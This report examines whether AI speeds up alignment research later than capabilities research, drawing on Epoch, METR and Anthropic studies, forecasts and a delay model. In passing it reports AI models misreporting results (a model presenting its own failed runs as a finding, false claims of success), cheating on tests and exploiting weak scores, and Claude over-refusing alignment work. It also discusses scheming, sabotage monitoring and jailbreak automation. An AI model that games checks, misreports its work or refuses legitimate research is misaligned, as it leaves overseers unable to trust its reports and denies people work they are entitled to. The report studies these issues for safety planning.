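Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Its employees graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

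Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failing grade. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

One mistake is especially relevant to alignment research. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it, because finding the error required looking at how the experiment worked.

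Newer models still had this problem. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's general capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models check each other's research.

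Epoch's results cover one small organization, whose staff set the standard themselves, but the results also include an example of a short lag. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now uses AI for part of this work. A person can tell fairly quickly whether a chart is acceptable.

METR found a similar pattern when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It tested them on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to imitate sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs and finding security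 flaws. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an opponent's actions.

Poor verification is only one possible reason for that weakness. Strategic judgment may be harder for current models, however easy it is to check. The two explanations are connected, because developers can more easily train models on tasks that a computer can score. The models METR tested may therefore have lacked the ability, in which case better prompts would not have brought it out.

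Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways. An evaluator who misses the cheating will overestimate what the agent can do.

Models are also improving at work that has no automatic score. The Remote Labor Index tests them on whole freelance projects in fields from architecture and animation to data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human ideas in Anthropic's August study but completed 8.3 percent of these projects, which shows that success on one kind of task can be a poor predictor of success on another. Many of the projects need visual skills that alignment research does not, so the lack of an automatic score does not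 fully explain the low figure.

### Bringing out ability or checking the result

A simple calculation shows how these problems limit the time that AI saves. Suppose that a research task takes a person *h* hours by hand, and that checking an agent's version takes *c* hours. The agent's work is acceptable with probability *p*. If it is not, the person does the task by hand. The person then works faster by a factor of

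*h* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*).

For a task that takes ten hours by hand, this gives:

| Time to check | Acceptable half the time | Acceptable 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 5 hours | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Better elicitation raises *p*, which helps a lot when checking is quick. When checking takes five hours, even a perfect agent can only double the person's speed, unless the person trusts it enough to check less. The calculation assumes that people catch every mistake, and the time saved is worth less if they miss some.

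In Anthropic's two experiments, difficulty in eliciting the agents' ability seems to have caused little of the lag. The agents needed a workspace, a shared forum and a reliable score, and in the first experiment they did better without detailed instructions. They beat the human results within hours or days. Most of the remaining work was building benchmarks, closing loopholes and testing whether methods worked elsewhere. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, because the researchers attributed the failure to poor elicitation of the model they were training.

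It is harder to attribute the lag to separate causes for open-ended research. GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding was hard to spot from the write-up, but it was also bad research, which faster checking would not have fixed. Some of the gap between test scores and useful work is therefore probably due to missing ability rather than a lag in using the model. The evidence suggests that checking is the larger obstacle where a good score exists, but it does not show which obstacle is larger for open-ended research, and it does not support a percentage for either cause in either setting.

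Researchers could learn more by having agents write many proposals for the same open-ended problem and giving experts weeks to examine them. If the experts found excellent proposals that a quick review had missed, checking would be the main obstacle. If they found none, the agents would need better elicitation or more ability. Neither Anthropic's nor Epoch AI's experiments included such a test.

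## Arguments and forecasts on whether safety research gains later than capabilities research

Nobody has measured whether AI speeds up safety research later than capabilities research, so estimates rest on arguments about the two kinds of work. AI agents have done best on tasks where a computer can score each attempt, and capabilities research has more such tasks. But safety research often needs less compute, so it may gain more from extra labor.

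### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. In "normal science", which includes most of biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are less exact, but further experiments or mathematics can settle many of them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, experiments and mathematics can't settle the questions in time, so people have to evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it.

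The categories depend on how an idea is checked, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research here because physicists could test its predictions.

Capabilities research involves many metrics to improve, along with some normal science. Alignment research includes both kinds of work as well as conceptual work. A team can measure how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests, then try to reduce the rate, which is the kind of problem Anthropic gave its agents. Other alignment research is closer to normal science, such as the discovery that a model trained to write insecure code also starts to misbehave in other ways. The conceptual work includes figuring out how a future model might deceive its developers and judging whether the combined evidence shows that a model is safe enough to use.

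Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as hard to automate as biology or physics. It has some advantages over them, because researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies also want AI to do other science that is hard to score, and the methods they develop for that should help alignment research too. But those methods may arrive late, because a company could automate its own capabilities research first and turn to biology only when its models are much more powerful.

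He worries most about conceptual work, since people have a poor record of agreeing on which philosophical or political arguments are right. But he doesn't assume that AI will be much worse at it than at other work. He considered the models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and people or AIs can develop philosophical arguments without waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work developers need from AI, and when. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system as good as top human alignment researchers mainly through experiments, and could then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. But he accepts that deciding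 whether such a system is safe is partly a conceptual task, so developers cannot postpone all conceptual work until they have one.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, by the alignment researcher David Africa (2026), gives rough dates for a similar division. In March he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. He was much less optimistic about *formalization*, which means turning a vague worry into a precise, answerable question. He expected AI to make people about twice as fast at this, with no sudden change for 18 months. He expected decisions about which research to pursue to be the last part that AI takes over.

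Africa's 18-month forecast runs to September 2027. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast much earlier, predicting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. If both forecasts are right, capabilities research could speed up many times over while formalization only doubles in speed. Africa thinks formalization is what holds back most of the research programs he considered, and by their own account, three of the five had not found the right precise questions. He calls the quantitative evidence thin because he knew of no good benchmark for formalization. He also warns that a better way of checking claims about alignment could, with little notice, make formalization much easier to automate.

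### The argument from undetected errors

Researchers may all agree that a piece of work is good and be wrong for the same reason. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that this could lead developers to release a dangerous model even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. In the paper's scenario, each AI agent in a series helps people study its successor. Every round ends with a safety assessment that estimates the probability that the successor is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the successor and use it to help assess the next model.

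Bowkis and colleagues first argue that progress is harder to measure in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it on the task of interest and try again. An alignment researcher cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the model or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the powerful model. People can make some judgments easily without exact rules, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-verify tasks on which human judgment is wrong in a consistent direction.

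The next difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose people start with a 20 percent probability that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each paper had a 90 percent chance of reporting such a result if the model is not scheming, and 30 percent if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model is as likely to pass the tests as any other. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 41, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. A safety assessment that treated the papers as independent could therefore be thousands of times too confident, even if no paper made a mistake in applying the theory.

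AI-written research will also contain its own mistakes. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so if reviewers consistently approve of a certain kind of error, training encourages it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The testers could easily spot these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a hard-to-verify task.

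In most sciences, repetition eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Correction is slower in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment research, slow correction can also be dangerous, because people might discover that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a misaligned model. Capabilities researchers can usually recover from their mistakes. If an AI system's bad advice ruins a training run, the company loses time and money but can start another.

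This last step is weaker for today's models than for future ones. If researchers misjudge a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe, they can still find the mistake later and learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but worry that methods tested on these models may fail on more capable ones.

They see two possible ways to train agents for this kind of judgment, since human approval alone is too unreliable. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need some way to tell whether it had. Or they could split a hard judgment into easier ones for people to check. Existing methods assume that people can combine the easier judgments simply, which is not true when those judgments share hidden assumptions.

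The argument is mainly about false confidence, but it also bears on the lag. Developers who know that AI-written research is unreliable can give it less weight than human research, so millions of AI-written papers might change their minds no more than thousands of human ones would. These developers would avoid some of the overconfidence, but get much less usable work from the same model. How much less depends largely on whether reviewers can find the errors.

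### Whether AI errors are harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems may make "alien" mistakes that people do not think to look for. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read. Eventually, people may be unable to follow the AI systems' arguments.

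People are not very good at finding human errors either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 mistakes, more than four per paper.

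There is reasonable evidence that AI systems make different mistakes from people. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than human code, but had more unused parts and more high-risk security flaws. Earlier research summarized in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that AI and human programmers share some mistakes but differ in ten bug patterns. Unfamiliar mistakes are not necessarily hard to find. Standard software can detect unused code, though a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

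There is some evidence from mathematics that AI-written work can look better than it is. Of more than 1,700 incorrect AI proofs examined in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that referees in another project complained that AI systems explain routine steps at length and new ones only briefly, which could lead readers to spend most of their time on the steps least likely to be wrong. Even so, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that human judges of the Open Proof Corpus proofs were right 90.4 percent of the time. A proof-checking program can be more accurate still, but most alignment research cannot be written as a proof.

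Results are worse where experts have to rely on judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. In the X-ray experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), people caught between 12 and 26 percent of the errors that specialized agents made. Other agents often caught errors first, so these figures don't show how many people would have missed. People also noticed different things than the agents did. In one experiment, a person saw that the measurements had drifted toward one structure in the material at the expense of another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection.

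The best AI reviewers find more inserted errors than human reviewers did in the older trials. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57 to 73 percent of subtle errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, while the weakest caught almost none. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

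All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven is a small number, but omissions should worry alignment researchers. If a reviewer says that a safety assessment ignores an important risk, people can look into that risk, but they have no easy way to check a claim that nothing is missing.

Litvak's study did not measure false alarms, which also take time to investigate. More AI comments do not always improve human review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert programmers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

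The claim that AI systems share errors has the best support. When reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* reviewers provides about as much evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5 percent of the questions. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5, and using different model families or instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

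These results are compatible with Litvak's, because the two kinds of study use AI reviewers differently. If one of six systems spots a mistake, a person can confirm it even if the other five miss it. But when all six approve a paper, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. So a developer can reasonably use many AI reviewers to search for faults, but should not treat their unanimous approval as proof of safety.

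None of these studies had the same reviewers look for naturally occurring errors in comparable alignment research by humans and by AIs. Most of the experiments used errors that researchers had inserted, which training had not selected for getting past reviewers. The studies therefore don't establish that AI errors are harder for people to catch, though the claim is plausible.

### A forecast for ten research areas

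Jan Wehner, an AI safety researcher, tried to predict the order in which areas of AI research will start to progress ten times as fast as they do with today's tools. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A higher score means the factor makes the area easier to speed up with AI, so research that needs little compute scores highly on the compute factor.

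The safety areas were

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- alignment theory;
- scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone;
- AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model can do;
- tests for dangerous capabilities.

On the capabilities side, he chose better algorithms for the initial training, later training methods, data, agent scaffolding, and the efficiency of training and running models. Averaging his scores within each group gives:

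| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

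Wehner concludes that most capabilities areas will reach a tenfold speedup before most safety areas do. But the two groups overlap. Interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability tests all score above pretraining research, which needs a lot of compute. Agent scaffolding scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04.

The overall result depends mostly on feedback and compute, which pull in opposite directions. Changing the weights shows how much:

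| Change to the weights | Safety | Capabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |
| All seven equal | 4.34 | 7.02 | 2.68 |
| No weight on scheming | 5.40 | 6.34 | 0.94 |
| No weight on feedback | 5.94 | 6.02 | 0.08 |
| No weight on compute | 4.03 | 7.27 | 3.23 |
| Weight on compute raised from 2.5 to 5.4 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |

Capabilities research stays ahead under most of these changes. Changing the compute weight alone reverses the order only if compute matters more than twice as much as Wehner thinks. That could be true if AI labor becomes so plentiful that processors limit nearly everything else. There would be almost no difference between the two fields if poor feedback hardly slowed AI down, which is hard to believe given the results of AI agents on open-ended research.

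The scores are less precise than they look. Wehner spent about a week on the project. He read a sample of papers and AI-written summaries of the daily work in each area, then scored each area himself. Each final score is a weighted average, with five eighths of the weight on his own score and the rest on ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. He says he is highly uncertain about both the scores and the weights.

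The scores also can't be converted into time. A difference of 1.24 points could mean that safety research gains a month later or three years later. Because the method adds up the factors, a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. Alignment theory, for example, gets 10 out of 10 for needing little compute but only 1.38 for feedback, and needing little compute won't help much if nobody can tell good theory from bad.

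Some of the scores may change as models improve. Once agents can do most tasks that take a week, a developer may need week-long tests to find out whether a new agent is better. Feedback in capabilities research would then slow down, except in areas such as efficiency, which researchers can measure quickly. Many safety experiments could still use short tasks. But Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's August experiment, expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only after a model has worked for a long time, so feedback in safety research may slow down too.

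### How safety research could keep pace

Experiments that need little compute could matter a lot if AI labor becomes abundant before processors do. Cotra's formula for Anthropic combines labor with compute for experiments. If labor has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.75 in safety research, ten times the labor with the same compute would make capabilities research 3.2 times as fast and safety research 5.6 times as fast. Safety research would need only 4.6 times the labor to match the capabilities speedup. But if the difficulty of checking results limited safety researchers to the equivalent of three times the labor, their work would go only 2.3 times as fast, a smaller speedup than capabilities research would get.

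Nobody has measured these weights, and some safety research takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have estimated that finding every feature in a model, meaning every concept it represents internally, would take much more compute than training the model. Carlsmith notes that experiments would also take a lot of compute if the usual initial training produced scheming models and researchers had to try many alternatives.

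Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that alignment could speed up along with capabilities without anyone giving it priority. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its research effort on alignment and keeps that share when AI systems do most of the work. If its workforce grows from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 100,000, the alignment workforce grows from 50 to 5,000. He adds that alignment might have a solution that keeps working as models improve, while capabilities research seems more like an endless series of better algorithms. He does not claim that 5 percent will be enough, because that depends on how hard the two problems are.

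A constant share of agents may not produce a constant share of useful work. If people can use only half as much of each alignment agent's output as of each capabilities agent's, then assigning 5 percent of agents to alignment provides about 2.6 percent of the usable research. The company would have to assign about 9.5 percent of its agents to alignment to raise that share to 5 percent. Greenblatt's argument therefore works best for alignment research that can be clearly scored, where alignment and capabilities agents may differ little in usable output.

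Better general research ability should also help both safety and capabilities researchers. An agent that writes and debugs experiments well can do so for either group, and a model that is better at noticing its own mistakes should produce more reliable alignment research. This makes a very long lag less likely for experimental work. It reduces the likelihood less for conceptual work if models learn mainly from tasks with clear answers and the skill does not carry over.

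### Who gets the models, compute and engineers first

Companies already employ people who can do alignment research but assign most of their researchers to capabilities, and they may do the same with AI agents. If a leading company's competitors were only a few months behind, it would have the same reason as today to spend its new labor on staying ahead. It could decide that more capable models are dangerous enough to justify shifting labor to alignment, but it would have to do so just when AI labor had become most valuable commercially. Even after publicly promising compute to its Superalignment team, OpenAI did not provide it.

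Alignment would therefore keep a constant share only if somebody stuck to that policy. A company might instead fund alignment only to the extent that misalignment harms its products. It would then work hard to stop a coding agent from deleting customers' files, but put much less effort into preventing a failure that might appear only in a future model. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop methods for judging hard-to-score work, since these methods make models more useful.

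Alignment researchers also need engineers to fit models to their work. Africa says Anthropic encourages all its staff to have AI do as much of their job as possible, and passes the limits they hit to the teams that train the models. Safety researchers at Anthropic can benefit from this. Those outside have no direct route to those teams and generally get new models later. Africa also reports that Claude refuses too many requests related to alignment research. Someone studying deception may need a model to write deceptive examples, which safeguards can block, while someone trying to make training cheaper seldom needs to request anything that looks harmful.

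## How a delay would affect safety plans, and proposals to shorten it

A late start for safety research matters only if it leaves too little time to finish the necessary work. Nobody knows how much work remains or how soon AI will become dangerous, but a simple model with invented numbers can show how these two quantities interact with the lag and which remedies would help most.

### An illustrative delay model

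Suppose that dangerous capability is *C* years away at the pace of human researchers without AI. Capabilities researchers need *L*꜀ years to get productive work from AI, and their progress then becomes *a* times as fast. Dangerous capability arrives after

*T* = *L*꜀ + (*C* − *L*꜀) ÷ *a*

years. Safety researchers work at human pace for *L*ₛ years and *s* times as fast after that. If *L*ₛ is shorter than *T*, the safety work they finish in time is

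*W* = *L*ₛ + *s* × (*T* − *L*ₛ),

measured in years of work at human pace.

Suppose *C* is 4, *a* is 2, *s* is 10, and making dangerous systems safe takes 8 years of work. The factor of 2 is close to METR's estimate of the speedup in overall progress at Anthropic. The other numbers are illustrative.

Without AI, safety researchers would have four years to do eight years of work. If both groups can use AI immediately, they have only two years but get 20 years of work done. The results with a lag are:

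| Safety lag | Capabilities lag | Danger arrives after | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 years | None | 2 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.75 years | 14 years |

If only safety research lags, each year of lag reduces the work done by nine years, because people do one year's work in the time that AI would have helped them do ten. The plan can lose 12 years of work, so it fails once the lag passes 12 ÷ 9, or 1.33 years. If both groups have the same lag, each year of it reduces the work done by only four years, because the late start also postpones the danger, and the plan survives a lag of up to three years.

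Faster capabilities research leaves less room for delay:

| Speedup of capabilities research | Danger arrives after | Safety work with no lag | Longest safety-only lag the plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 20 years | 16 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 13.3 years | 7 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 10 years | Under 3 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 8 years | None |

With a speedup of 4, a safety lag of one year leaves only one year of safety work, all of it done at human pace. A lag that would be tolerable at the current pace could therefore make the plan fail if AI became much better at capabilities research.

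The example assumes a speedup *s* of 10, which favors safety research. For ten times the labor, Cotra's formula gave speedups of 3.2 or 5.6, depending on the weight given to labor. If *s* is 5.6, the longest tolerable safety lag falls from 16 months to about 8. If *s* is 3.2, safety researchers finish only 6.4 years of work, so the plan fails even without a lag.

The effect of a shared lag on safety work also depends on these speedups. Each year of lag reduces safety work by *s*/*a* − 1 years. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the lag has no effect, and if AI speeds up capabilities research more, the lag helps.

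### What the delay model leaves out

The delay model assumes people can divide safety work among any number of agents. But some of the work may come in steps that each depend on the one before, as when theorists need one concept before they can look for the next. Suppose three of the eight years consist of such steps and AI only doubles their pace. With no lag, the steps take 18 months, which fits into the two years available. If the safety lag is longer than one year, they no longer fit. If capabilities research is four times as fast, they do not fit even without a lag, and adding agents would not help because the steps must be done in order.

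AI-written research may also be wrong. If half of it is useless and people can tell which half, *s* falls from 10 to 5, and the longest tolerable lag falls from 16 months to 6. Unnoticed errors are more dangerous. With a one-year lag, safety researchers would believe they had done 11 years of work and that the system was safe to use, although only 6 years of it were sound.

A lag may also end suddenly. Models keep improving while nobody knows how to use one of their abilities, so whoever finds the right method may get a large gain at once. A sudden gain in safety research would make up for some of the lost time. After a lag of 18 months, a speedup of 13 instead of 10 would be enough to finish the eight years of work. But a sudden gain in capabilities research would make a shared lag much more dangerous. If both groups waited 18 months and capabilities research then became four times as fast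 instead of twice as fast, safety researchers would finish 7.75 years of work instead of 14, just short of the eight the plan needs.

Finally, the danger is probably spread over time rather than confined to a single date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which the risk of catastrophe rises with capability, and safety knowledge reduces all later risk. In that model, safety work finished earlier protects people for longer, so a late start is worse than one would estimate from the total amount of work alone.

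### How small a change could rescue the plan

With an 18-month lag for safety research alone, the plan ends 1.5 years of work short. The table shows the smallest change that would be enough if everything else stayed the same:

| Type of proposal | What it changes | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools in advance, document research, give safety teams early access | Safety lag | From 18 months to 16 |
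| Improve scores, reserve compute for safety | Speedup of safety research | From 10 to 13 |
| Make capabilities researchers wait for new models | Capabilities lag | From none to about 3.6 months |
| Slow capabilities research | Speedup of capabilities research | From 2 to 1.86 |

The changes are small because the plan only just fails. With a capabilities speedup of 4, the safety lag would have to fall from 18 months to less than 3. The table does not show which change is easiest to make. Researchers can build tools on their own, but only a company's leaders or a government can slow the company's capabilities research.

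### Tools that are ready before the model arrives

People could shorten some of the lag by preparing before a new model exists. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of automation. In *pipeline automation*, AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, such as writing tests for bad behavior or labeling the features that interpretability researchers find inside a model. In *research automation*, AI also does a growing share of the work of choosing and testing new ideas. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thought people could already automate many safety pipelines but was much more skeptical that 2025 models could automate research.

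He wants pipelines that improve as soon as someone plugs in a new model, as AI code editors do. Suppose a safety team plans to have a new model watch other AI agents for signs of sabotage. Before the model arrives, the team can set up the monitoring and prepare to test the model for collusion with other agents, deliberate underperformance and serious misalignment. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and starts using it if it passes.

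This shortens two steps of the lag: eliciting the model's ability and reorganizing work around it. It can also give people a head start on changes that AI will do little to speed up. Hobbhahn expects improvements in physical security and changes in a company's culture to take months or years. A team whose method needs a large training run may need a long time to persuade the company to provide the compute.

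The cost can be modest. Hobbhahn sketches a $2.5 million organization devoted to automating one safety idea. It would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on experiments and $400,000 on a final series of runs, each with twice the compute of the last. The funder would pay for larger runs if the results improved predictably with compute; otherwise, the organization would close or try something else.

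But the tools may not stay useful for long. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worthwhile, because a head start of even a few months would let people use each model to make the next one safer. The gains from scaffolds also seem to be shrinking as models improve, which suggests teams should put more effort into tests and less into elaborate scaffolds.

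A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was raising money for such an organization, thought setting up all the infrastructure outside the large AI companies could take more than two years. In the delay model's main example, dangerous capability would arrive before then. The commenter also hoped that good tools could make current models as useful for safety research as the next generation would be without them. That is possible for some tasks, but gains in the elicitation experiments varied greatly from task to task.

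Another commenter worried that automating experiments but not the theory behind them might make companies feel ready to let AI improve itself before they had an account of alignment that would hold for much more capable systems. Pipelines would not fix this, because they automate only what people already know how to do.

Companies have adopted some pipeline automation. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The company compared the system with bounties run between April and September on its safeguards against biological weapons. This is progress on a task that suits automation well, since a jailbreak either gets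 past the safeguard or does not. Google DeepMind has an engineering team for automated alignment research, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

### When safety tools speed up capabilities research

Of the remedies he considers, Wehner is most excited about safety researchers building their own automation tools. He accepts a significant risk that these tools will also speed up capabilities research, but he expects safety research to gain much more. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had kept a startup proposal private because of the same risk.

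The delay model suggests that a tool doesn't always help safety overall, even if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose the safety lag is 18 months and a new tool raises the speedup of safety research from 10 to 13. If the tool also raises the speedup of capabilities research from 2 to 2.12, the whole benefit disappears. With no safety lag, the capabilities speedup would have to reach 2.6 to cancel the gain. So the longer the safety lag, the less a tool can speed up capabilities research before its benefit to safety is lost.

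A test for deception would probably do less to advance capabilities than a general research agent, which a capabilities team could use right away. However, companies are already building their own general research agents, so a safety group that builds another may add little to what capabilities teams have. The risk is larger if the group publishes a method that the companies have not yet found.

### Better scores, test problems and records

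In Wehner's forecast, poor feedback is the largest disadvantage of safety research, so several of his remedies are meant to make progress easier to measure. He recommends training more *model organisms*, models with a deliberate flaw, so that researchers know what a detection method should find. He also wants better experiments for comparing oversight methods, and simulated contests in which one AI tries to sabotage a task while another tries to detect the sabotage. A benchmark of safety research tasks would show how well agents can do them.

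These remedies shorten the checking step and also help with elicitation. Going by Wehner's numbers, they could matter a lot. If safety research had feedback as good as that in capabilities research, its average score for ease of automation would rise by 1.18 points, almost the entire 1.24-point difference between the two fields.

That is probably unrealistic, because some alignment questions cannot be scored before it is too late. Agents also exploit weak scores, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Hobbhahn expects teams to need measures that can sort thousands of AI-written proposals, and people assigned to work out how an AI system might game those measures. One commenter suggested giving each measure numbered versions, rewarding people who find flaws, keeping part of the test secret, and having people check 1 to 2 percent of the results by hand. This work would require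 the same experts that alignment research is already short of.

Wehner and Hobbhahn also recommend that people write detailed research proposals for agents to carry out later. Hobbhahn thinks that in fields where researchers can run many projects in parallel, it could make sense for them to spend a good part of their time writing proposals instead of doing the research themselves. This would slow their current work, and the benefit is uncertain. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents did about equally well with a human idea and with their own. Proposals may be more useful for open-ended problems, where agents have more trouble turning a promising direction into a workable experiment.

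A cheaper proposal is for safety researchers to publish their notes and failed experiments, and even record their brainstorming sessions, so that developers have more examples for training or for agents to read. In Wehner's forecast, giving safety research as much data as capabilities research would raise its average by only 0.08 points, because he gives data very little weight. Carlsmith thinks the shortage of data could be a more fundamental barrier than the shortage of effort or money. The elicitation experiments give his view some support, because a few excellent examples sometimes recovered most of a hidden ability. If the same holds for alignment research, a small collection of outstanding work that includes the reasoning behind it could be more useful than a large archive.

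By late 2026, researchers had built benchmarks for many known alignment failures. Conceptual work was further behind, and in March, Africa knew of no good benchmark for formalization.

### Early access for safety teams

A company could let its safety researchers use a new model before its capabilities researchers do. Wehner suggests a head start of one month. Hobbhahn would also give trusted outside groups early access if they work on safety or on defenses against misuse.

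Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. The company describes the rule as experimental. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested legislation with a longer waiting period. According to Patel (2026) in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, this could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

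A waiting period delays capabilities research by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 10 percent faster than the last, a 14-day wait sets capabilities research back by about 1.3 days. Four such waits a year would set it back by about five days, and four 90-day waits by about 33. Safety researchers gain more than capabilities research loses if they can use the new model during the wait, but 14 days is still short compared with a lag of many months.

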